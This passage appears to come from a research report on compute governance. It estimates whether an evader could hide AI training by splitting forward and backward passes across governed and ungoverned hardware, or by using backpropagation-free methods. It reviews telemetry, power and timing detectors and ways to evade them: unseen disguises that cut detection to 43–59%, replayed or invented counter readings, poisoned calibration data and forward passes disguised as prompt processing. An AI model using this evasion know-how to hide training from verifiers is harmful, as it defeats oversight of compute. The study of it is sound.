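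They also tested letting the GPU run each step with weights that were one update behind, so that it didn't have to wait for the CPU. In tests on two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, this did no harm if it began after the first few dozen steps. A verifier therefore can't rely on the wait for new weights to slow a split run much. But the delay doesn't remove any FLOPs, so it leaves the theoretical limit unchanged.

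In 2021, the connection between CPU and GPU carried only 32 gigabytes a second, which was one reason for caution about offloading. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) revisited offloading on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and a Grace CPU in one package. The link between them carries 900 gigabytes a second, 28 times as much. If slow links had been the main obstacle, some of the work in the forward and backward passes could now have moved to the CPU.

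Both passes stayed on the GPU, and Lian and colleagues moved part of the optimizer's work back there too. The backward pass computes the first layers' gradients last, but the next forward pass needs those layers' new weights first. A slow CPU update at that point would leave the GPU idle, so the GPU updates those weights. The complete system trained up to 2.5 times as fast as *ZeRO-Offload* and up to 67% faster than training on the GPU alone. The second comparison shows that giving the CPU a suitable part of the optimizer's work can speed up training.

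The measured times show that the CPU is fast enough to update the weights but too slow to run the backward passes. Lian and colleagues' optimizer took 0.61 seconds to update 8 billion weights on the Grace CPU. At the 239 trillion FLOP/s that their system reached with a smaller model, the GPU would need about the same time to run the forward and backward passes on 3,000 tokens. With larger batches, the CPU can finish its update before the GPU finishes both passes. Larger batches don't help the CPU run backward passes, because that work grows with every token. Even at its peak speed, the CPU could run backward passes on only about 94 tokens a second with a model of this size.

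Later systems divide the work the same way. Yuan and colleagues store all the weights in host memory and send them to the GPU one layer at a time, which let them train a model with 120 billion parameters on a single H200. The GPU still runs both passes, including any recomputation, and the CPU runs only the optimizer. In *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the GPU reads some weights from host memory without copying them first. This system trained up to 1.68 times as fast as *ZeRO-Offload*, again with only weight updates on the CPU. *GreedySnake* (2025) extends offloading to solid-state drives and also keeps both passes on the GPU.

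Developers of the largest models use parts of this approach too. NVIDIA's tuned setup for training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200 systems moves the optimizer's data off the GPU. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) found that, in tests with a 72-billion-parameter model, offloading slightly lowered the GPU's power draw but raised the total for the module that holds both the GPU and the host processor. A verifier who measures power would therefore do better to measure the whole module than the GPU alone.

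These systems were built to make honest training as fast as possible, and none was used to test forward passes on one processor with backward passes on another. Their designers rejected slow divisions of the work that an evader without a better option might accept. Their choice to keep both passes on the GPU therefore doesn't prove that the split is impossible. They also assumed that one owner controls both processors and can change the software on each, and that the two share a machine or a fast local network. An evader would often have slower links and a verifier checking the governed side, so a split run would probably perform worse than these systems do. The speed of the CPUs gives a verifier stronger evidence than these design choices do.

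### CPU speeds in the gain formula

Lian and colleagues compare the peak speeds of one GPU and one CPU in three generations of hardware. The GPU was 60 times as fast as the CPU in the DGX-2 (the V100 server that Ren and colleagues used), 136 times as fast in the DGX-A100, and 330 times as fast in the GH200.

These ratios understate the gap in the older servers, which have several GPUs for each CPU. The DGX-2's 16 GPUs combined are about 480 times as fast as its two CPUs combined, and the DGX-A100's eight GPUs combined are about 540 times as fast as its two CPUs combined. The GH200 has one of each, so it has more CPU power relative to its GPU power than either older server.

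The next generation reversed that. The GB200 has two B200 GPUs for each Grace CPU, according to *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a B200's peak as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using Lian and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the Grace CPU, the two GPUs together are about 1,500 times as fast as the CPU.

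The table shows the gain formula applied to these ratios, on the assumption that all the host CPUs are ungoverned and do nothing else, and that transfers take no time. Under these conditions, the split gives the CPUs the full gain of 1.5.

| Hardware | GPUs per CPU | Total GPU speed divided by total CPU speed | CPUs alone, relative to open training on the GPUs | CPUs with the split, relative to open training on the GPUs | Time for a 100-day run with the split |
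|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 | 8 | 480 | 0.21% | 0.31% | 88 years |
| DGX-A100 | 4 | 540 | 0.18% | 0.28% | 99 years |
| GH200 | 1 | 330 | 0.30% | 0.45% | 60 years |
| GB200 | 2 | 1,500 | 0.07% | 0.10% | 274 years |

With the highest measured gain, 1.65, the GH200 run would take 55 years instead of 60. The GPU would be almost idle throughout, because the CPU could keep up with only enough forward passes to use about 0.15% of the GPU's capacity.

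A verifier who monitors accelerators can therefore largely ignore the CPUs beside them. To finish a 100-day run within three years, an evader using the split would need ungoverned capacity equal to about 6% of the governed fleet's. Supplying that capacity with CPUs would take about 20 Grace CPUs for every one already in a fleet of GH200s, and about 90 for every one in a fleet of GB200s. One undeclared GPU for every 16 governed ones of the same type would provide the same capacity.

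## Experiments that detect training from chip telemetry

An evader who used undeclared accelerators for the backward passes would still run the forward passes on governed chips, where a verifier can take measurements. Two studies from 2026 tested what such measurements reveal, one by reading a GPU's built-in counters and the other by timing the GPU's answers to computing tasks. Later work measured or simulated chips' electricity use.

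### Nine counters, read once a second

In June 2026, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine measurements that recent Nvidia GPUs already report: how busy the processor and the memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the PCIe link to the host. Reading these once a second does not noticeably slow the GPU and reveals nothing about the model's weights or data. An earlier system that read more detailed counters made programs take 13 to 54 times as long to run.

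Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to servers with eight B200s. Of these, 867 trained a model (421 of them disguised), 352 ran inference, and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They count 162 distinct workloads, although the categories in their table add up to 149.

They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, labelled each window as training or something else. It labelled 98.2% of all windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. These figures include disguised runs, but the classifier had been trained on other runs with the same disguises.

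The false alarms would be a problem at scale. A GPU that only runs inference produces 120 windows an hour, so a 3.1% error rate would produce about four false flags an hour. A data centre with 10,000 such GPUs would produce about 37,000. A verifier would have to raise the threshold or act only on repeated flags, and either would make short bursts of training easier to miss.

When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier's accuracy on that model was at least 99.4%. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU model were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. A verifier therefore needs recordings from a range of GPU models, but not from every one. All the GPUs in the study came from Nvidia.

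### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and defender for five rounds. In each round they wrote new disguises for training and retrained the classifier on recordings of them. They produced 20 families of disguise. Some changed how hard the GPU worked or how much memory it used, some imitated other programs or mixed training with them, and some spread training over several GPUs. In the last round the evader could inspect the classifier.

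A real evader may disguise training in a way nobody has catalogued, so the most useful test trains the classifier on all but one family of disguises and then measures how well it detects the family left out.

| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Families | Lowest detection rate for a family | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spread over several GPUs | 4 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
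| Training on one GPU | 14 | 59% | 94% |
| Designed with access to an earlier classifier | 2 | 43% | 65% |

The two families in the last row had detection rates of 43% and 87%. The family with the 43% rate used LoRA, which leaves a weaker trace but is poorly suited to pre-training, so this result is weak evidence about hiding the pre-training of a frontier model. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a family, it detected that family every time, so the low rates apply to disguises the verifier has never seen. Keeping the classifier secret would not prevent evasion, because the disguise with a 59% detection rate required no inside knowledge.

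The first row matters most for large runs, which need many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rates to the regular exchanges of data between GPUs during training, which are hard to disguise on every GPU at once. Their largest tests used eight GPUs in one server, but frontier runs use thousands across many servers. They expect training at that scale to remain distinctive but did not test it. They wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, so an evader who wrote custom GPU programs might hide training better.

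With those reservations, the experiments show that training is hard to hide when all of it runs on monitored GPUs and the verifier can trust the counters.

### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy measurements to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the other signals. They reason that training uses three times as much energy as inference, and that an evader cannot avoid this while still updating the weights.

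Training takes three times as much energy per token as inference, but it may draw the same power. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters processes 1 million tokens on a GPU that draws 400 watts and uses 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. Inference takes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which requires 32 kilojoules and 80 seconds. Training takes 96 kilojoules and 240 seconds. A power meter would read 400 watts in both cases. To notice the difference, the verifier has to know how many tokens the GPU processed, and none of the nine counters records that.

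The energy per operation also varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 25-fold range on an A100 across number formats and data values. Within the 16-bit format common in training, the range was still twofold. A verifier that doesn't know the format could easily miss a threefold difference in operations, and one that does has only a small margin for detecting it.

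The same study calculates how much hidden work a chip could do without a power reading revealing it. The verifier has to accept any energy use that the declared work could plausibly explain, so if that work used less, the chip could use the difference for hidden work. Even when the verifier can confirm the number format of the declared work, the hidden work could reach 66% of the chip's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, or 116% in faster 8-bit arithmetic. These are upper limits, but in a test an A100 did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. Under the strictest assumptions, the limit falls to about 6%. One of those assumptions is that the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for that is ready to deploy.

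The classifier's success therefore probably depends more on patterns over time than on total energy. The version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend works in two stages. The first uses every feature to separate AI work from other computing. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that an evader cannot pass simply by matching the levels of an inference chip. As a result, the second stage does not directly test for the threefold difference in energy.

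The argument also assumes that the backward pass runs on the monitored chip. If it runs elsewhere, the governed GPU in the example uses 32 kilojoules for its million tokens, the same as for inference. The hidden site uses the other 64 kilojoules, and the verifier has no meter there. The evader is then limited mainly by the hidden site's computing capacity, which the governed chips can effectively increase by a factor of about 1.5 in full training.

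### How a split run might appear to a verifier

No experiment in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* or its appendices moved the backward pass off the monitored GPUs. The disguises that used several GPUs spread complete training steps across them, and Rahman and Tajdari monitored every GPU involved.

The closest case is a side analysis in which Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, could identify training. It could not, because 35% of the 286 non-training configurations fell within the range for training. Nine of the 286 configurations ran an image-recognition network's forward pass without the backward pass or the optimizer. Since Rahman and Tajdari counted these as non-training, a classifier that labels the governed half of a split run "inference" would be correct by their definitions.

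A second study suggests that classifiers would give it that label. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update, which appears as a brief dip in the current. Adding a rule to detect this dip raised detection of the hardest disguise from 48–88% to at least 98%.

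A split run would move both the backward pass and the optimizer's update off the governed chip, leaving only the forward pass. That workload is very close to Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of inference, which were forward passes with the same batch sizes as training and no text generation. Their classifier was in effect trained to label the governed chip's part of a split run as permitted inference.

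Kimpson's detector might do better, because it flags any departure from the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it. Prompt processing is a forward pass over many tokens at once, much like the forward pass in training, so the detector would probably flag a split run on a chip declared to do only text generation. But most chat services also process prompts, and when the reference recordings included prompt processing, the detector flagged only 1 window in 170. An evader running such a service could plausibly pass off the forward passes as prompt processing.

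The counters might also detect a split run's data traffic. A GPU serving a model by itself sends out only a few bytes per token, but a governed A100 in a split run of GPT-3 would have to send about 1 to 18 gigabytes a second, depending on how much the other side recomputes. Two of the nine counters measure traffic over PCIe, which this data would normally cross. But nobody appears to have tested them for this purpose, and services that spread a model over several servers also send activations between those servers.

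Metering the power of a whole data centre is less promising. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that appears when thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, about once a second. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. But it searches only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. An evader whose hidden site has 5% of the governed fleet's capacity would train at 7.5% of the fleet's normal speed. A step that normally takes one second would then take about 13, which is 0.075 cycles a second and well below the range. The forward passes would also occupy only 2.5% of the fleet, whereas the simulated training runs accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. A verifier could search for slower rhythms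 in longer recordings, but the signal would still be faint.

### Whether the verifier can trust the counters

All the results from built-in counters assume that the readings are genuine, but operators read the counters on their own hardware with their own software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could report invented values, or replay a recording of permitted work while training in secret. A better classifier would not help, because the data it received would look normal.

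Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need:

- a way to read the counters that the operator cannot alter
- a signature on each reading from a key built into the hardware, with safeguards against replaying old readings
- proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

Current chips lack the first of these, as Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of covert compute. The problem is smaller when the evader rents GPUs from a cloud provider, because the provider controls the host machine and can read the counters itself.

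An external power meter can check some of a GPU's reported readings. On a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. During ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the counter was accurate when nobody interfered with it. The plug also measured power use that the GPU's counters missed. Several disguises kept the CPU busy, which raised the computer's power use outside the GPU from about 70–80 watts to 180–230. A meter on the whole server might therefore detect backward passes run on the host CPU, but it would miss those run at another site.

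External sensors also have weaknesses. The verifier needs physical access to the hardware, and a detector like Kimpson's needs recordings of the permitted work that contain no training. When 18 windows of training were added to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, detection of one disguised run fell from 100% to zero. False alarms did not increase, so they gave the verifier no warning.

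### Measurements on untrusted GPUs

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor its host. The verifier sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and times the response. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. The paper tests four tasks on an older T4 and an H100.

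| Task | Part of the GPU tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | General computing units and memory | Answers took longer when a language model ran alongside, and longer still with a larger model |
| Perform a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | General computing units | Answer times were more predictable than for the hash search, and also rose with competing work |
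| Solve a puzzle by multiplying large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI | Larger language models caused longer delays |
| Hash random data stored in the GPU's memory | Memory | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host's memory |

For the memory task, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data and asks for a hash of it at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit in the H100's memory alongside this data, so part of the data moved to the host's memory and the answers came back noticeably late.

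The first three tasks ran continuously, which increased power use and slowed the language models. The memory task had almost no effect on power use or speed, but it takes up three quarters of a standard H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indications of use rather than proof. They set no alarm thresholds and report no error rates. In their main experiments, the competing work was always inference, so the results do not show whether the tasks can distinguish training from inference. The three computing tasks mainly show how busy a GPU is, and a GPU can be just as busy with the forward passes of a hidden training run as with serving customers.

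The memory task would restrict ordinary training more than a split run. Reserving 60 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes leaves 20. Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per weight before counting activations, so each GPU would have room for about 1.25 billion weights. In a split run, the GPU would do only forward passes, which take 2 bytes per weight, so it would have room for about 10 billion.

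## Training methods that need no backward pass

The 1/q rule limits an evader only when some of the work has to run on ungoverned processors. A few training methods use only forward passes, so they could run entirely on governed chips that a verifier allows to do inference. The offloaded share q is then close to zero, and the rule sets no useful limit. The evader's remaining obstacle is the number of forward passes these methods need.

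### Estimating a slope from two forward passes

Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient by changing the weights and measuring the loss. James Spall published the most common version in 1992. At each step, it draws a random direction z, which has one random number for every weight. It moves all the weights a small distance ε along z and runs a forward pass to get the loss. It then moves them the same distance the opposite way from the starting point and runs a second forward pass. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2ε, is the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying that slope by z gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

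estimated gradient = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε × z

where L is the loss and w the weights. An optimizer can use this estimate in place of the ordinary gradient.

For example, if the loss is w₁² + 2w₂² and the weights are (1, 1), the loss is 3 and the true gradient is (2, 4). If the random direction is (1, −1) and ε is 0.1, the loss is 2.83 at (1.1, 0.9) and 3.23 at (0.9, 1.1), so the slope is (2.83 − 3.23) / 0.2 = −2. The estimated gradient is −2 × (1, −1) = (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the first weight. With a step size of 0.1, this estimate would still lower the loss to 2.72, but the true gradient would lower it to 1.36.

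The direction (1, 1) would have given an estimate of (6, 6). The average of (−2, 2) and (6, 6) is (2, 4), the true gradient. The estimates are correct on average but individually noisy, so the method has to average over many directions or take many small steps.

### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

Two forward passes measure the slope in one direction, but a model with d weights has d independent directions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows that if each step averages n random directions, the squared length of the estimate is on average (d + n − 1)/n times that of the ordinary gradient. With n = 1, this factor is 2 for the two-weight example above and 8 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. Nearly all of that length is noise, so the optimizer has to take much smaller steps to keep the noise from ruining the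 model.

More directions per step would reduce the noise but take more compute. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the number of directions has to grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the relative noise constant. Each forward pass also takes more compute in a larger model, so the compute per step grows with the square of the model's size, rather than in proportion to size as it does with backpropagation.

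Fine-tuning slows down much less than this suggests. Malladi and colleagues prove that the slowdown can depend on the loss's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves sharply, instead of on d. If most directions are nearly flat, noise along them does little harm. They assume that the model has already trained for a long time on a similar objective, which is true of fine-tuning but not of training from scratch. In their experiments, the method worked only when prompts made the new task resemble the model's original one. It also learned about as fast adjusting every weight as adjusting only a small LoRA adapter, which would be surprising if the number of weights determined the speed. However, they did not measure the effective rank of a large language model, because that would take too much compute.

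### The break-even number of steps

Suppose a zeroth-order method needs K times as many steps as backpropagation. With one direction per step, each step takes 2 units of compute, where a unit is one forward pass over a batch. Governed chips that perform G units a day can complete G/2 of these steps, which are worth G/2K ordinary steps. Splitting the forward and backward passes would instead give the evader U/2 ordinary steps a day, where U is the capacity of the ungoverned processors. The zeroth-order method is therefore faster when

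G/2K > U/2, or K < G/U

With 100 governed units and 5 ungoverned ones, K has to be below 20. At 20, both methods complete the equivalent of 2.5 ordinary steps a day.

K must count forward passes rather than steps, because a method can also use more compute within each step, on extra directions or larger batches. An ordinary backpropagation step takes 3 units, so the total compute is 2K/3 times that of backpropagation. If K is 20, the method uses about 13 times as much compute.

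An evader with less hidden hardware has a higher break-even value of K, but may still find the method too slow. If that hardware has only 1% of the governed fleet's capacity, the break-even value is 100, and a run that normally takes 100 days would take about 18 years with either the method or the split. To finish the run within three years, K would have to be about 16 or less, and to finish within 18 months, about 8 or less. These two limits apply even to an evader with no hidden hardware.

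### Fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues designed MeZO to save memory. It could fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on one 80-gigabyte A100, whereas backpropagation with Adam needed eight. In their main test, they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta, on 1,000 examples from each of 11 tasks. The best variant of MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it on seven tasks. MeZO took 20,000 steps of 16 examples each, while backpropagation took 625 steps of 8 examples each. MeZO therefore used 32 times as many steps and 64 times as many examples, so K is 64. They fixed both numbers of steps in advance, so some tasks may have needed fewer steps.

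With RoBERTa-large, an older model with 350 million parameters, MeZO took 100 times as many steps as backpropagation and was still less accurate. On six classification tasks with 512 examples per class, it averaged 80.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for backpropagation. The gap was wider with 16 examples per class. *AdaMeZO* (2026), which proposes an improved version of MeZO, reports average accuracies in that setting of 64.8% for MeZO and 73.0% for backpropagation.

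MeZO can look much better when measured in time. Malladi and colleagues report that it took half as many GPU-hours as backpropagation for the 30-billion-parameter model. But backpropagation ran inefficiently, on eight GPUs with only one example on each. They also caution that the advantage depends heavily on the implementation. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model that fits on one GPU with either method, their timings imply that MeZO would take about 33 times as long as backpropagation.

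The results are very different when the alternative is reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies are zeroth-order methods suited to tasks where the only feedback is a score for each answer. They create a population of randomly perturbed copies of the model, score each copy's answers, and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of only 30 to fine-tune seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In most cases they needed less than 20% as many evaluations as reinforcement learning to match its accuracy, which puts K below 1.

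*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with much larger populations. It introduced EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, as LoRA does. The copies can then share most of their matrix multiplications, and the method runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO on the same GPU in the same time. GRPO uses about 4 units of compute on each batch of answers, 1 to generate them and 3 to train on them, so equal compute corresponds to a K of about 2. The break-even value of K is still 20, because the ungoverned processors would have to perform the same 2 units of backward pass.

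The difference probably comes from the feedback. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch of ordinary fine-tuning data, and a zeroth-order method can only approximate it. When reinforcement learning has a single score for a whole answer, it must estimate which tokens deserve the credit, so its gradient is noisy too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the weights gives a steadier estimate than sampling each token at random, but they have no direct evidence for this yet, and their accuracy comparison covers only one narrow task. Sarkar and colleagues found that EGGROLL beat GRPO on school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. They also used EGGROLL to improve a 14-billion-parameter model on harder problems, but could not compare it with GRPO, which needed too much memory.

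Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, found that zeroth-order fine-tuning with many directions per step and fewer steps gave better results than MeZO with less compute. They tested this on six datasets, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Because the comparison is with MeZO, it shows that K can fall but does not give its new value.

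*Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) reduced the overhead of each step. With a 14-billion-parameter model, a complete training step took 1.16% longer than the same amount of inference. The training passes could share batches with ordinary users' requests. A classifier that looks for the hardware patterns of backpropagation would probably miss this kind of training.

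Network traffic would not help much either. Unlike a split run, a zeroth-order run moves very little data, because its machines can generate the same random directions from a shared seed and exchange only losses or scores. Malladi and colleagues calculate that a full record of fine-tuning a 66-billion-parameter model would take up less than 0.1 megabytes.

A verifier would do better to rerun samples of the declared inference or take snapshots of the weights, as with a split run. The training method works only if the perturbations change the loss, so a precise enough rerun would reveal different output probabilities. Snapshots would have to include any small matrices added to a frozen model.

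For small fine-tuning jobs, the comparison with a split run hardly matters, because an evader could do the whole job on one undeclared GPU, which a scheme aimed at large clusters would probably not find. At the speed Malladi and colleagues measured, 20,000 steps with the 30-billion-parameter model would take about 33 hours on one A100.

### Pre-training

The noise should matter most when training from scratch, and experiments support this. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web text. The loss stalled near 8.5 with the two-pass method but fell below 3.0 in the same number of steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Giving all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8, so the model trained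 with the two-pass method had learned very little. A 770-million-parameter model reached 8.01 with the two-pass method, compared with 2.84 with AdamW.

These runs compared only equal numbers of steps, so they do not directly rule out a K of 20. But the smaller model made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps, so 20 times as many steps probably would not have closed the gap. Using the extra compute for 20 directions per step would still leave the squared noise about 18 million times as large as the squared gradient.

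Much larger populations can work for very small models. Sarkar and colleagues trained a six-layer recurrent network with a hidden size of 256 to predict text one character at a time. Such a network reads text in order and carries a fixed-size memory forward. With a population of 1,048,576, its loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation. This took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer, which corresponds to a K of about 270. A smaller population might have matched the transformer with less compute, but the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, and a stronger optimizer such as Adam would probably have lowered its loss.

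Chaubard and colleagues reduced the noise by dividing a model into separate recurrent networks, each trained on its own part of the data with its own loss, so that perturbations to one network added no noise to the others. With 8.44 million parameters and about 150 GPU-hours, two networks reached a loss of 1.76 nats (natural-log units) per byte. A single network reached 2.00 to 2.11 with the standard method and 2.21 with EGGROLL. These results compare zeroth-order methods with one another, so they do not give a K. Dividing the model also prevents the networks from learning shared features together.

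The table compares the available estimates of K with the break-even value of 20.

| Training | Source | Model | Ordinary method | K | Below 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Malladi and colleagues | OPT, 13 billion parameters | Adam | 64 | No |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Malladi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 350 million | Adam | Over 100 | No |
| Fine-tuning on scores | Qiu and colleagues | Seven models, 0.5–8 billion | Reinforcement learning | Below 1 | Yes |
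| Fine-tuning on scores | Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | About 2 or less | Yes |
| Pre-training | Sarkar and colleagues | Small recurrent network | Stochastic gradient descent | About 270 | No |
| Pre-training | Ma and colleagues | GPT-2 design, 355 and 770 million | AdamW | No match reached | Probably not |

Nobody appears to have pre-trained a frontier-scale model without backpropagation, or shown that K stays below 20 for pre-training at any useful size. If K grew in proportion to the number of weights, as the basic theory suggests, it would be far higher for a frontier model than for these small ones. But that theory was too pessimistic about fine-tuning, and *Position* (2026) argues that zeroth-order optimization is underexplored rather than underpowered. A verifier should therefore watch for better pre-training results, but currently has no evidence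 that an evader could build a frontier model this way.

### Forward passes that speed up backpropagation

Noisy estimates can still help pre-training if backpropagation supplies the gradient. In Ma and colleagues' ZO-Curv, one group of processors runs ordinary training steps. A second group uses only forward passes to estimate the loss's curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes as each weight changes. The optimizer uses this estimate to decide how far to move each weight. With the 770-million-parameter model, ZO-Curv reached AdamW's final loss in 3.98 hours instead of 7.53, not counting the second group's work.

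An evader would gain little by assigning the curvature estimates to governed chips, because the ungoverned processors could get most of the benefit alone by using Sophia, an existing optimizer that estimates curvature with an occasional extra backward pass. Ma and colleagues found that Sophia took only 6–12% longer per step than ZO-Curv when it updated its curvature estimate every ten steps. If both methods need about the same number of steps, the governed chips provide a gain of 1.06 to 1.12, rather than the apparent 1.9. If they also ran the training steps' forward passes, the limit on the gain would rise from 1.5 to about 1.6 or 1.7.

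## Compute shares in published pre-training and reinforcement-learning runs

An evader's maximum gain depends on how much of the forward pass the ungoverned processors must repeat and how much of the run consists of forward passes. Technical reports on large models contain evidence on both, and suggest a maximum between about 1.33 and 1.5 for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, the maximum can be lower than that or several times higher, depending on how many tokens the model generates for each token it trains on.

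### Recomputation in recent pre-training runs

Developers rarely publish r, the recomputed fraction, but many list the operations that their chips repeat during the backward pass. Those operations' share of the forward pass gives a rough estimate of r.

The newest example is *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a November report on training with Chinese accelerators. The training software stores the outputs of the slowest operations, up to a memory budget set by the developers, and the chips recompute the rest. On 1,024 chips, with sequences of 262,144 tokens, this shortened each training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds. If the earlier setup recomputed every layer in full, each step took about 4 units of work at 7.2 seconds per unit, and saving 2 seconds would reduce r from 1 to about 0.72. Communication and the optimizer also take time, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

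*Motif 3* (August 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token. Its developers recomputed most intermediate results throughout pre-training. They kept a few, including the combined output of each layer's experts, which may let the chips skip the experts' last matrix multiplication during recomputation. Based on the model's dimensions, that multiplication is about a sixth of the forward pass, and the final vocabulary layer, which the chips do not repeat, is another 7%. If the chips repeat everything else, r is roughly 0.75 to 0.95. For fine-tuning on sequences of 256K tokens, where activations used even more memory, the developers recomputed every transformer layer in full.

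DeepSeek recomputed much less. *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU AI Act's threshold, before counting attention or later training. The model passes several parallel streams of values from layer to layer, which adds to the activations. To save memory, DeepSeek recomputed most of these values and all the normalised layer inputs, but avoided repeating compute-intensive operations. The parallel streams lengthened each stage of training by 6.7%. Even if recomputation caused all of that increase, r would be only about 0.2. This estimate does not cover the whole run, because DeepSeek may have recomputed other parts of the model.

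Host memory offers another way to keep r low. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University moved activations to host memory between the forward and backward passes, with almost no loss of speed. Tao and colleagues had rejected this method for lack of bandwidth; two thirds of their activations came from the experts. The two results may be compatible, because GLM-5's developers also recomputed selected operations, which left less data to move. NVIDIA's training software supports the same combination. The inputs to an expert's first matrix are large and take a lot of computation to rebuild, so they suit host memory better than recomputation.

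*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers recomputed its feed-forward layers and part of its attention, even with sequences of only 4K tokens. It is unclear whether this included the experts. If it did, r would be two thirds or more, because the feed-forward block accounts for two thirds of the FLOP that involve weights in a standard transformer layer. If not, r would be much lower. The developers rejected full recomputation because it slowed training by several tens of percent.

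Older models also vary in how much they recompute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes recomputing the experts' last multiplication and part of attention, among other operations, and moving the remaining activations to host memory. The model's dimensions imply that r was about 0.3. Meta recomputed nothing when it pre-trained Llama 3 on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

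The table shows the results of applying the earlier formulas to these estimates, assuming that the governed chips send every activation that the ungoverned processors do not recompute.

| Model | Estimated r | Highest gain over processors that store all activations alone | Highest gain over processors that recompute the same fraction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
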